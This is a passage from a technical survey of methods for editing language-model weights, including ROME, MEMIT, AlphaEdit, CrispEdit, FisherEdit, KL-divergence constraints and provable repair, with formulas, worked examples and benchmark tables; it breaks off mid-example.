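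In the two-weight example from the second section, ROME's formula gives exactly (0.1, 0.9), the change with the smallest average side effect.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports that keys in several families of language models still overlap after the covariance correction, and attributes the failure of long series of edits to this overlap.

### MEMIT and many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. It replaces the exact constraint with a sum of squared errors over the old and new keys. Solving this problem in the same way gives the change Δ to a layer's matrix:

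Δ = R K₁ᵀ ( C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ )⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts. R contains the gap between the desired and current output for each key. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, where λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

With a single new key k, the layer makes only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If s is 4, the fraction is 80 percent, and doubling λ lowers it to 67 percent. The unintended effect on every other key shrinks by the same factor, so for a single fact, a larger λ weakens the edit without making it more selective.

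MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the representation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, measures what is still missing, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues up to layer 8. This assumes that a change made in an early layer still points in roughly the same direction when it reaches layer 8. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*. The cosine between a change and its effect at layer 8 was 0.72 for changes made in layer 7 but only 0.34 for layer 4. They propose optimizing the target at the first edited layer instead, then running the model forward to get the targets for the others. This takes no more computation, and it improved several recent editing methods.

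The table gives percentages for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
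| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and got worse from 32. Each test only compares the probabilities of two answers, and ROME's final scores are what a model would get by guessing between them. MEMIT's scores come from the same lenient test, and its efficacy was far lower in the fifth section's comparison, where models wrote their own answers.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

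ROME's creators used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and on average, edits worked best near the layers that tracing identified. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best around layer 18, near the center of the MLP effects found by tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the strength of the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit there.

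At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Much of that variation probably comes from the last layer, the only one tested where ROME's average success was below 96 percent. Tracing therefore had little variation left to explain in this test. But tracing also added little for measures of generalization and locality, for fine-tuning and MEMIT, and for another model and dataset.

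They then tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than about 3 percent of additional variation. They suggest this is because a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

Tracing may still help in choosing which token and which type of component to edit. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, as tracing had suggested. Fine-tuning the late attention weights instead made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but the model still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was.

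Later studies mostly support the criticism. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. Park and Jo found that how well tracing predicts editing success varies between diffusion models. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in layers with weak tracing effects. Two other localization methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing itself is unlikely to explain the difference. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients for the old and new answers to choose the layer instead. Developers can also try several layers, as Yang and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

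### Consequences that do not follow

A change to one fact usually implies changes to others. ROME and MEMIT install a single association, from a subject to an answer, and have no step for identifying what else must change.

The clearest failure is that an edit to a fact doesn't carry over to its reverse. An edit that makes the model name someone else after "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't change what it outputs about Tim Cook's job. The edited sentence uses Apple's key and a sentence about Tim Cook uses his, so the edit affects the latter only to the extent that the two keys overlap. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues state that each direction needs its own edit.

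The model is more likely to get a consequence of an edit right when it starts from the edited subject, because the prompt still triggers the new value. After a ROME edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, GPT-2 XL continued "People in Tirana's twin city speak the language of" with "the Chinese", which requires combining the new fact with an old one. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby.

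These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such two-step inferences succeed. The same samples also include unintended consequences. When an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting Curie with inventing the first vaccine. When another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The value vector for "Microsoft" apparently brought other associations with it, despite the KL penalty meant to preserve what kind of thing the subject is. The larger GPT-J still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game.

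One likely reason the outcome varies so much is that two facts can be logically connected without having the gradient similarity that Qin and colleagues measured.

### Damage from repeated edits

The formula for a single edit protects keys that are typical of Wikipedia text. It doesn't specifically protect the keys of earlier edits, so a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. Small side effects also add up. Suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each leak 3 percent of their change to the same unrelated key. The total leak is about 0.03 × √1,000, or 95 percent of the size of a full edit, if the changes point in unrelated directions, and 30 times the size of a full edit if they all point the same way.

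In an early study, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J's accuracy on neighboring facts declined steadily as either ROME or MEMIT made CounterFact edits one at a time. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. Even ten ROME edits caused the drift toward Belarus and Albania that the audit in the third section found.

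*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to the edited matrix's norm and condition number. The norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The condition number is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction, divided by the smallest nonzero factor. A 2 × 2 identity matrix stretches every direction by 1, so its condition number is 1. Adding 9 to its first entry raises the condition number to 10, and small errors in the first direction then grow ten times as much as errors in the second. In LLaMA-3-8B, both the norm and the condition number rose substantially as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated.

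Their alternative multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) instead of adding to it, which leaves the norm and condition number of W unchanged. The method chooses the orthogonal matrix that best maps the new keys to their new values while keeping the outputs for old keys nearly the same. In tests on three models, it improved editing performance by 12 percent over existing methods and kept about 96 percent of the models' general ability.

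An edit can keep W's norm and condition number stable and still change the model's behavior. For example, a random rotation of W's outputs would preserve both but ruin the layer. The term that keeps old outputs in place must therefore provide most of the protection for other behavior.

### Edits to behavior other than facts

A ROME edit needs a key that appears when the correction applies and not otherwise. A person's name often works as this key, but the Python rule from the first section has no obvious equivalent. The word "Python" appears both in the request for a Queue class and in the question about Julia, so an edit attached to its key could easily affect both. Moral judgments pose a similar problem because they have no named subject, so *CounterMoral* takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action.

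Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether editing can install a person's way of judging. Nine experts had scored business proposals on six criteria, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B give the same scores as each expert. They used AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that restricts the update to protect other knowledge, with a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Averaging their results over the nine experts gives the following rates of exact agreement:

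| Method | Exact agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 16.1 |
| Prompt with examples | 27.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 33.3 |

Editing beat fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but by at most 5 points, while fine-tuning was ahead by 26 points for one of the others. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits experts whose judgments are already close to the model's. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly, since editing brought no gain for the expert closest to the unedited model and one of its largest gains for the most distant expert.

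When the researchers added each expert's stated criteria to the editing input, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points. The experts had written these criteria after scoring, so the criteria may not describe how they actually judged. The target of the edits was also unstable, since only 37.5 percent of scores stayed the same when experts rescored some proposals about three months later. Average accuracy rose from 16.1 to 21.7 percent after the first edit and to 25.4 percent after the sixth, but adding more examples after that produced no consistent gain. The study measured agreement with the experts and didn't test for side effects.

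Edits work better for the narrower task of suppressing a particular passage. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* deals with passages that a model repeats from its training data. Each neuron in an MLP contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed output vector, one column of W. The method finds neurons that contribute to the next word of the passage and changes their output vectors so that they favor that word less. Another least-squares formula limits the effect on the scores of all other words.

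The researchers tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced, restoring the original weights after each one. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using different ways of choosing words, still produced a close copy. REVS is an earlier method that also edits output vectors. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that the edit spoiled when the same words appeared in other contexts.

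| Method | Vector updates per passage | Still recoverable (%) | Same words spoiled elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, small budget | 5 | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| New method, large budget | 19 | 2.1 | 53.3 |
| REVS | 376 | 32.0 | 4.1 |

Much of this damage occurs because the formula protects other words but not other contexts, which ROME's least-squares problem protects by protecting other keys. A changed output vector acts wherever its neuron is active, so the suppressed word can become less likely in sentences where it belongs. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely reflected the damage, moving by less than 0.4 points with the small budget.

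The advantage over REVS didn't hold on the three other models tested, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable. When the researchers kept the edits instead of restoring the weights, 50 edits with the small budget raised OLMo-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 16.6 to 17.9. After 100 edits, the increase averaged 53 and ranged from 1.5 to 108, depending only on the order in which they applied the same edits.

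## Can the rest of the model's behavior be protected by a constraint?

The lower bound on spillover in the second section applies to plain fine-tuning, whose loss covers only the corrected examples. A developer can also write the protection of other behavior into the problem:

minimize L(θ) subject to D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε

Here L is the loss on the corrections, θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, D measures how much the model's behavior has changed on some reference data, and ε is the largest change the developer will accept. Ikram and colleagues start from a problem of this form in CrispEdit.

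### Penalties, projections and hard limits

A hard limit keeps D below ε, even if that leaves the correction incomplete. A penalty adds λ × D to the loss, so a large enough improvement in the correction can outweigh a side effect. A projection removes the directions that most affect the model's outputs on the reference data from each weight change and keeps the rest.

The two-weight model from the second section shows the difference. The correction is again to raise the output on (1, 1) by 1, and the mix is again nine (1, 0) inputs to one (0, 1) input. D is the average squared shift on that mix, and L is the squared error.

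| Constraint | Weight change | Shift on (1, 1) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (0.09, 0.83) | 0.92 | 0.076 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | (0.05, 0.47) | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| Hard limit, D ≤ 0.04 | (0.07, 0.60) | 0.67 | 0.040 |
| Projection that freezes the first weight | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.100 |

A penalty with λ of about 5.6 would give the same result as the hard limit. In practice, a developer can set ε directly to the largest acceptable change, but has to find a suitable λ by trial. The projection completes the correction but has the largest side effect, because it ignores the second weight's smaller influence on the reference data.

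Ikram and colleagues avoid a penalty mainly because of the computation it requires. The reference data are usually much larger than the list of corrections, and with a penalty the developer must evaluate the model on them throughout training. A projection can use statistics that the developer computes once and reuses for later corrections.

### Activations, weights or outputs

Methods also differ in what they hold fixed. AlphaEdit is designed to keep a layer's outputs the same on reference text. If only that layer's weights change, keeping its outputs the same also keeps the model's answers on that text the same. This condition is stricter than necessary to preserve the answers, because a change in the layer's outputs may not affect them after passing through later layers.

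Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in turn, restrains the weights themselves. It adds this penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an output changes with weight i, so the penalty is larger for moving an influential weight. Each Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix F.

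A third option is to limit the KL divergence between the base and changed models' output distributions. For a small weight change Δ, this is closely related to the weight penalty, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, derive:

KL(base‖changed) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The divergence is zero at Δ = 0 and can't go below zero, so it has no first-order term. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F, because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, but this loses information about how weights act together. Suppose the only reference input in the two-weight model is (1, −1). Raising both weights by 0.5 leaves the model's output on that input unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.5 shifts it by 1. The diagonal penalty is the same for both changes.

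### AlphaEdit's exact guarantee

MEMIT penalizes changes to a matrix's outputs on keys from ordinary text. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) aims to prevent these changes entirely. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains the reasoning behind AlphaEdit. Let W be the matrix to edit and K₀ a matrix whose columns are the reference keys.

1. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the reference keys use it.
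2. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of U₀, and form the projector P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps only its part in the unused directions, so PK₀ = 0.
3. Allow only weight changes of the form ΔP.

The guarantee follows in one line:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

It holds for any Δ, however large, and for any number of edits. It also holds when several layers are edited. On the reference text, the first edited layer produces the same outputs as before, so the next edited layer receives the same keys, and so on.

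AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term makes the correction, the second protects earlier corrections, and the third keeps the weight change small. Writing X for ΔP and R for V₁ − WK₁, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

X = R K₁ᵀP ( K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + λI )⁻¹

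With a single new key k and no earlier edits, this simplifies to X = R(Pk)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀPk). If k lies entirely in directions that the reference keys use, Pk = 0 and AlphaEdit can't make the edit.

The guarantee covers only the reference keys and their combinations, and the projection can make side effects on other keys worse. Suppose the reference keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the edit targets the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection restricts the edit to the third direction. The key (0, 0.6, 0.8) isn't in the reference data, but it has the same third entry as the target, so it receives 100 percent of the change. Without the projection or any other correction for ordinary text, it would have received 64 percent, the cosine between the two keys.

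### Leakage through an approximate null space

The reference keys usually have at least a small component in every direction, so K₀K₀ᵀ has no zero eigenvalues. The exact null space contains only the zero change, and no edit is possible. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. This means PK₀ is not exactly zero, so each edit slightly changes the outputs on the reference keys.

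Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the size of (W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀, where Δ is the total weight change. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection.

Their own method, BetaEdit, restores a penalty for changes on the reference keys. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projector periodically, for example every 1,000 edits. The table gives each method's efficacy on CounterFact, in percent, for edits made to LLaMA3-8B one fact at a time. All three methods included a term protecting earlier edits.

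| Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |

AlphaEdit still worked on GPT-J, where its efficacy was 82.6 percent after 10,000 edits. BetaEdit also lost locality as edits accumulated. On LLaMA3-8B, the share of neighboring facts the model predicted correctly fell from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits.

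Protecting earlier edits also protected general ability. In one test on LLaMA3-8B, the MMLU score after 2,000 edits was 10.0 without this term and 59.8 with it. Liu and colleagues prove that the term makes the total weight change smaller, assuming that successive edits never point in opposing directions. The smaller change probably doesn't fully explain why the model kept its general ability, because the distance the weights move is a poor guide to lost ability (see the second section).

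The protection also depends on editing at the subject's last token. When Liu and colleagues instead edited at the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is", efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was 54.7 percent after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even with the history term. This is a serious problem for corrections such as the Python rule, which have no subject name to edit at.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) repeated the original tests using the published code, editing 2,000 facts in batches of 100. On Llama3-8B, efficacy was 99.3 percent, compared with 98.9 percent in the original paper, and locality was 69.0 percent, compared with 67.9 percent. The study could not reproduce one result, the consistency of generated text with the edited fact, which scored 32.4 in the original paper and 3.4 in the repeat.

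Locality on the unedited model was 89.5 percent, so AlphaEdit lost about 20 points on neighboring facts even at a scale where it performed as claimed. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and fell after about 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan also report that many edits reduced the models' general ability and changed how they refused unsafe requests.

### How much the projector contributes

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default projector for Llama-3-8B was almost the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so the projection removed very little of a typical weight change.

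They then ran three tests. Disabling the projector barely changed efficacy, generalization or locality over most of the range of λ, which sets the strength of λ‖ΔP‖², the term that keeps weight changes small. Varying λ from 0.00001 to 10 with the projector in place had a much larger effect. At the lowest value, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude and performance collapsed. Lowering the threshold, so that the projector removed more directions, improved locality but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. They conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes mainly from the λ‖ΔP‖² term.

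Their other results complicate this conclusion. First, once λ is large enough to prevent collapse, its exact value matters little. On Llama, reducing it from 1 to 0.001 changed the average of the three scores by only 0.8 points. Second, the projector may contribute more than the first test suggests. With λ at 0.001, locality on Llama was 75.0 percent for AlphaEdit and 72.2 percent for a version of FisherEdit that penalizes all weights equally. According to the formulas, these methods differ only in the projector. The difference in locality is larger than the variation between random seeds, though it comes from single runs.

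None of these tests removed the term for earlier edits, which Liu and colleagues found essential. Overall, the evidence suggests that small weight changes and protection for earlier edits account for most of AlphaEdit's effectiveness, and that the projector adds a little.

### CrispEdit's curvature constraint

CrispEdit, from February 2026, protects the model's outputs instead of one layer's activations. After a small weight change Δ, the loss on the reference data is approximately

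L_ref(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of this loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. If training had fully minimized this loss, g would be zero and the developer could simply require ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ε. Developers don't normally train language models to that point, so g isn't zero.

Ikram and colleagues get around this with a Bregman divergence. Let z be the scores the model gives to the possible next tokens, z₀ the base model's scores, and ℓ the loss as a function of the scores. The divergence is

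ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀) · (z − z₀)

The last term subtracts the first-order effect, so only curvature remains. For the usual text loss, this expression works out to exactly KL(base‖changed). Its second-order approximation is ½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

G = average over the reference data of JᵀH_zJ

J contains the rate at which each score changes with each weight, and H_z is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. In the two-weight model, H_z is 1 and G is the matrix K from the second section. For language models, G equals the Fisher matrix, so CrispEdit and elastic weight consolidation approximate the same matrix in different ways.

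CrispEdit computes the eigenvectors of G and removes those with the largest eigenvalues until a set share of the total curvature is gone, 70 to 90 percent in the main experiments. It then fine-tunes on the corrections, projecting every gradient onto the remaining low-curvature directions.

G is too large to store, with a trillion entries for a single 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces each layer's part of G with two smaller matrices. One, A, describes which input directions the reference text uses, and the other, S, describes which output directions affect the model's predictions. Together they have two million entries in this example. The curvature for a pair of directions, one eigenvector of A and one of S, is the product of their eigenvalues. The projection rotates the gradient into these directions, sets the entries with high curvature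 to zero, and rotates the result back.

Suppose an input direction has an eigenvalue of 10 and an output direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The curvature for this pair is their product, 0.1, so CrispEdit may allow a change there. A projection based on activations alone would block the change, because the reference text produces large activations along that input direction.

Ikram and colleagues tested the idea on a network small enough for them to compute the exact curvature. They trained it on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing. Projections based on the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and K-FAC all gave similar trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining the old one. Projection based on activations did clearly worse.

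They then made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, training five layers and using Wikipedia text as reference data. They scored the edited models with the realistic test from the third section. The table gives percentages for zsRE. The last column is the unweighted average of MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
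| Unedited model | 2.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 46.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 63.8 |

CrispEdit lowered the benchmark average by less than 1 point on each of the three datasets tested. Within that average, ARC-Challenge fell by 3 to 4 points and GSM8K rose. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a score near 58 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and changes of this size could be noise.

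CrispEdit's lead depended on the instruction that the realistic test puts before the question. With the question alone, AlphaEdit had higher efficacy on two of the three datasets, including WikiBigEdit, where it scored 73.9 percent and CrispEdit scored 28.4 percent. LocFT-BF's score also calls for some caution, because its original paper reported 99 percent efficacy on zsRE with the same number of edits.

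The published algorithm projects the gradient onto low-curvature directions, but it never measures the divergence during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the divergence stays below any particular ε. Adam then rescales the projected gradient, so the actual step may partly leave those directions. The experiments didn't test near-scope behavior.

### Too strict in theory, too loose in practice

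Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the null space of G. If a weight change leaves the layer's outputs unchanged on every reference input, it also leaves the model's scores on those inputs unchanged, so JΔ = 0 for each input and therefore GΔ = 0. CrispEdit's exact constraint thus allows every change that AlphaEdit's does, and possibly many more. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit's projector restricts almost nothing.

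The two results concern different null spaces. The proof is about the exact null space, which is so restrictive on real reference data that it usually allows no change. To make edits possible, AlphaEdit has to raise its threshold until it allows edits in nearly every direction, and the default projector that Yang and colleagues examined uses such a threshold. Ikram and colleagues give the same explanation for why AlphaEdit damaged general ability in their tests. The proof doesn't cover the approximate null spaces that both methods use, so the experiments have to show which approximation is better.

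Intermediate thresholds don't solve the problem. The directions that reference keys use are often the same ones a new fact needs, which is why efficacy fell so much when Yang and colleagues strengthened the projection.

### FisherEdit's weighted penalty

FisherEdit removes the projector and brings the idea of elastic weight consolidation to direct edits. It minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ × Σ Fᵢⱼ × Δᵢⱼ²

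where Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to one entry of the matrix, which Yang and colleagues estimated from 1,000 MMLU examples. Each row of the matrix has its own solution:

δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ ( K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ )⁻¹

Here δᵢ and rᵢ are the i-th rows of Δ and R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's importance values. If the two weights in the running example have importances 0.9 and 0.1 and λ is very small, the formula gives (0.1, 0.9), the change with the smallest average side effect. Computing the importances took about 18 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took almost 11 hours.

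The table shows part of the comparison on CounterFact after about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The scores come from CounterFact's usual comparison of two answers.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.0 | 58.1 | 41.6 |
| MEMIT | 48.0 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

This is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 method for the fine-tuning baseline but don't report its learning rate, stopping rule or number of passes through the data. The model received the edits in sequence, so the baseline probably never returned to earlier batches, and the table has no breadth-first version like those in the fifth section. The baseline also did much better on another model, Olmo-3-7B, where its efficacy was 95.2 percent.

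FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is small. When Yang and colleagues tuned AlphaEdit's λ, FisherEdit's lead in average score shrank to 0.3 points on Llama, though it stayed at 1.9 on Qwen and 1.0 on Olmo. Over three random orderings of the edits on Llama, locality was 73.9 percent for FisherEdit and 73.8 percent for AlphaEdit, and FisherEdit's lead came from generalization. So although the purpose of weighting by importance is protection, it did not measurably improve protection for neighboring facts in that comparison.

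Setting all the importances equal lowered locality from 75.7 to 72.2 percent in a single run. Replacing only the top 1 percent of importances with a typical value caused about half of that drop. This suggests that a small fraction of the weights matters a great deal for preserving behavior.

### Limits on the output distribution

A limit on KL divergence applies to behavior directly, so a developer can use it with any training method. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, propose setting such a budget before training:

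minimize the task loss subject to average KL(base‖changed) ≤ δ

The average covers general prompts, which needn't resemble the training task. The base model comes first so that every possible change is measured from the same starting point. If a developer instead measured each step from the current model, the Fisher matrix would change throughout training, and distances for different runs would not be comparable.

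For small changes, the constraint becomes ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2δ, and the best direction is −F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the task loss. Yuan and colleagues compare directions by how much they reduce the task loss per unit of √(ΔᵀFΔ). In the two-weight example, this ratio is 2.0 for the change (0.5, 0.5), 3.2 for (0, 1) and 3.3 for (0.1, 0.9).

In training, they fine-tuned only selected layers, because they expected some layers to offer more efficient directions, but they didn't enforce the budget. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which normally reason before answering, on questions and final answers without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B steadily increased the divergence and reduced reasoning performance. For several choices of layers, fine-tuning only those layers improved performance on the target task while preserving reasoning and general ability.

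For larger changes, the direction of the KL divergence also affects which side effects it detects. Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001, and training raises this to 0.05. KL(base‖changed) is 0.046, while KL(changed‖base) is 0.148. KL(base‖changed) averages over the base model's outputs, so it gives little weight to answers that the base model almost never produced. It is more sensitive when training removes something the base model often did.

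A small KL divergence can also hide a reversed preference between two rare outputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, calculated the smallest divergence at which this can happen. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities qᵢ and qⱼ, with qᵢ larger. To make the second token at least as likely as the first, the divergence KL(base‖changed) must be at least

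(qᵢ + qⱼ) × KL( (s, 1 − s) ‖ (½, ½) ), where s = qᵢ / (qᵢ + qⱼ)

The cheapest way to do this leaves all other probabilities alone and divides the pair's total evenly.

| Base probabilities | KL to reach a tie | KL to swap the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.832 |
| 0.008 and 0.002 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 |

The base model prefers the first token by four to one in both rows, but reversing the preference takes a hundred times less KL divergence when the tokens are rare. So no single KL limit above zero can protect every preference. For a particular pair of tokens, the formula gives a divergence threshold below which the preference can't reverse. A developer has to apply this threshold to each prompt separately, because the average divergence can be low even if it is high on a few prompts.

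Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. One matched the base model's probabilities for the ten likeliest tokens other than the training answer. The other penalized the model only when a preference between two of those tokens became weaker than in the base model. On 998 held-out examples, probability matching gave a lower KL divergence (0.049 against 0.075) but reversed more preferences (7.4 against 5.7 percent), while ordinary fine-tuning reversed 15.4 percent. The first two methods rank differently on the two measures partly because strengthening an existing preference raises the divergence without reversing anything. The experiment covered only fairly likely tokens, so the evidence on rare outputs comes from the theorem alone.

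### The reference data

Each of these constraints protects only the behavior represented in its reference data. AlphaEdit and CrispEdit used Wikipedia text, and FisherEdit used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Neither kind of data represents the base model's tone with a distressed user or the way it explains a Python error, so constraints built from them would not be designed to preserve those behaviors.

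A constraint built from English reference text may not protect the model's behavior in other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's keys in English and in distant languages such as Hindi occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so English text may not protect the directions used for Hindi. The same separation also limits the damage to Hindi from an English edit, because less than 8 percent of the edit's effect carried over to Hindi keys. Verma and colleagues studied whether edits transfer between languages and didn't measure side effects.

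Adding more reference data of the same kind may not help much. CrispEdit preserved benchmark scores with as few as 100 reference examples, while fine-tuning without any projection damaged them considerably. A small sample seems enough to identify the directions that support broad abilities. Protecting near-scope behavior requires its own examples, such as the prompts C3PO generates.

A developer also has to keep examples of the fault out of the reference data. If the data for the Python correction include coding questions that the base model answered with long explanations, the constraint will preserve the behavior that the correction should remove.

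## Can a weight change be guaranteed to satisfy the correction?

The constraints in the previous section limit side effects only approximately, and they don't guarantee that the correction succeeds. In provable repair, the developer writes the correction as exact conditions on the network's outputs, and an algorithm looks for a weight change that meets all of them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents the method for image classifiers and an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which are much smaller than language models.

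### Why a weight change moves activation boundaries

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Sotoudeh and Thakur's running example is a small network with one input, x. For x between 0 and 2, its output is

y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

The second unit switches on at x = 1, its activation boundary. Suppose a developer raises that unit's weight from 1 to 2, so that it computes max(0, 2x − 1). This makes the output steeper where the unit is on, but it also moves the boundary to 0.5, so the output at x = 0.7 now depends on the second unit.

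In a deep network, one weight change can switch many units on or off, and each switch changes the formula for the output. Finding weights that meet exact conditions is therefore NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Separating activations from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy, the activation channel, processes the input normally and determines which units are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output using those on/off settings, regardless of the inputs to its own units. Both copies start with the original weights, so the combined network initially computes the same function as the original.

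The repair changes only the value channel, so it can't move any activation boundary. For a given input, the output is then linear in the weights of any single layer. Changing two layers at once would break this linearity, because the changed weights would be multiplied by each other. For smooth activation functions, the value channel uses the tangent line at the activation channel's input, so the output is still linear in one layer's weights.

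In the example, the correction requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The current outputs are −0.5 and −1. Let a and b be the changes to the two units' weights, and c the change to the second unit's constant. Then

output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a
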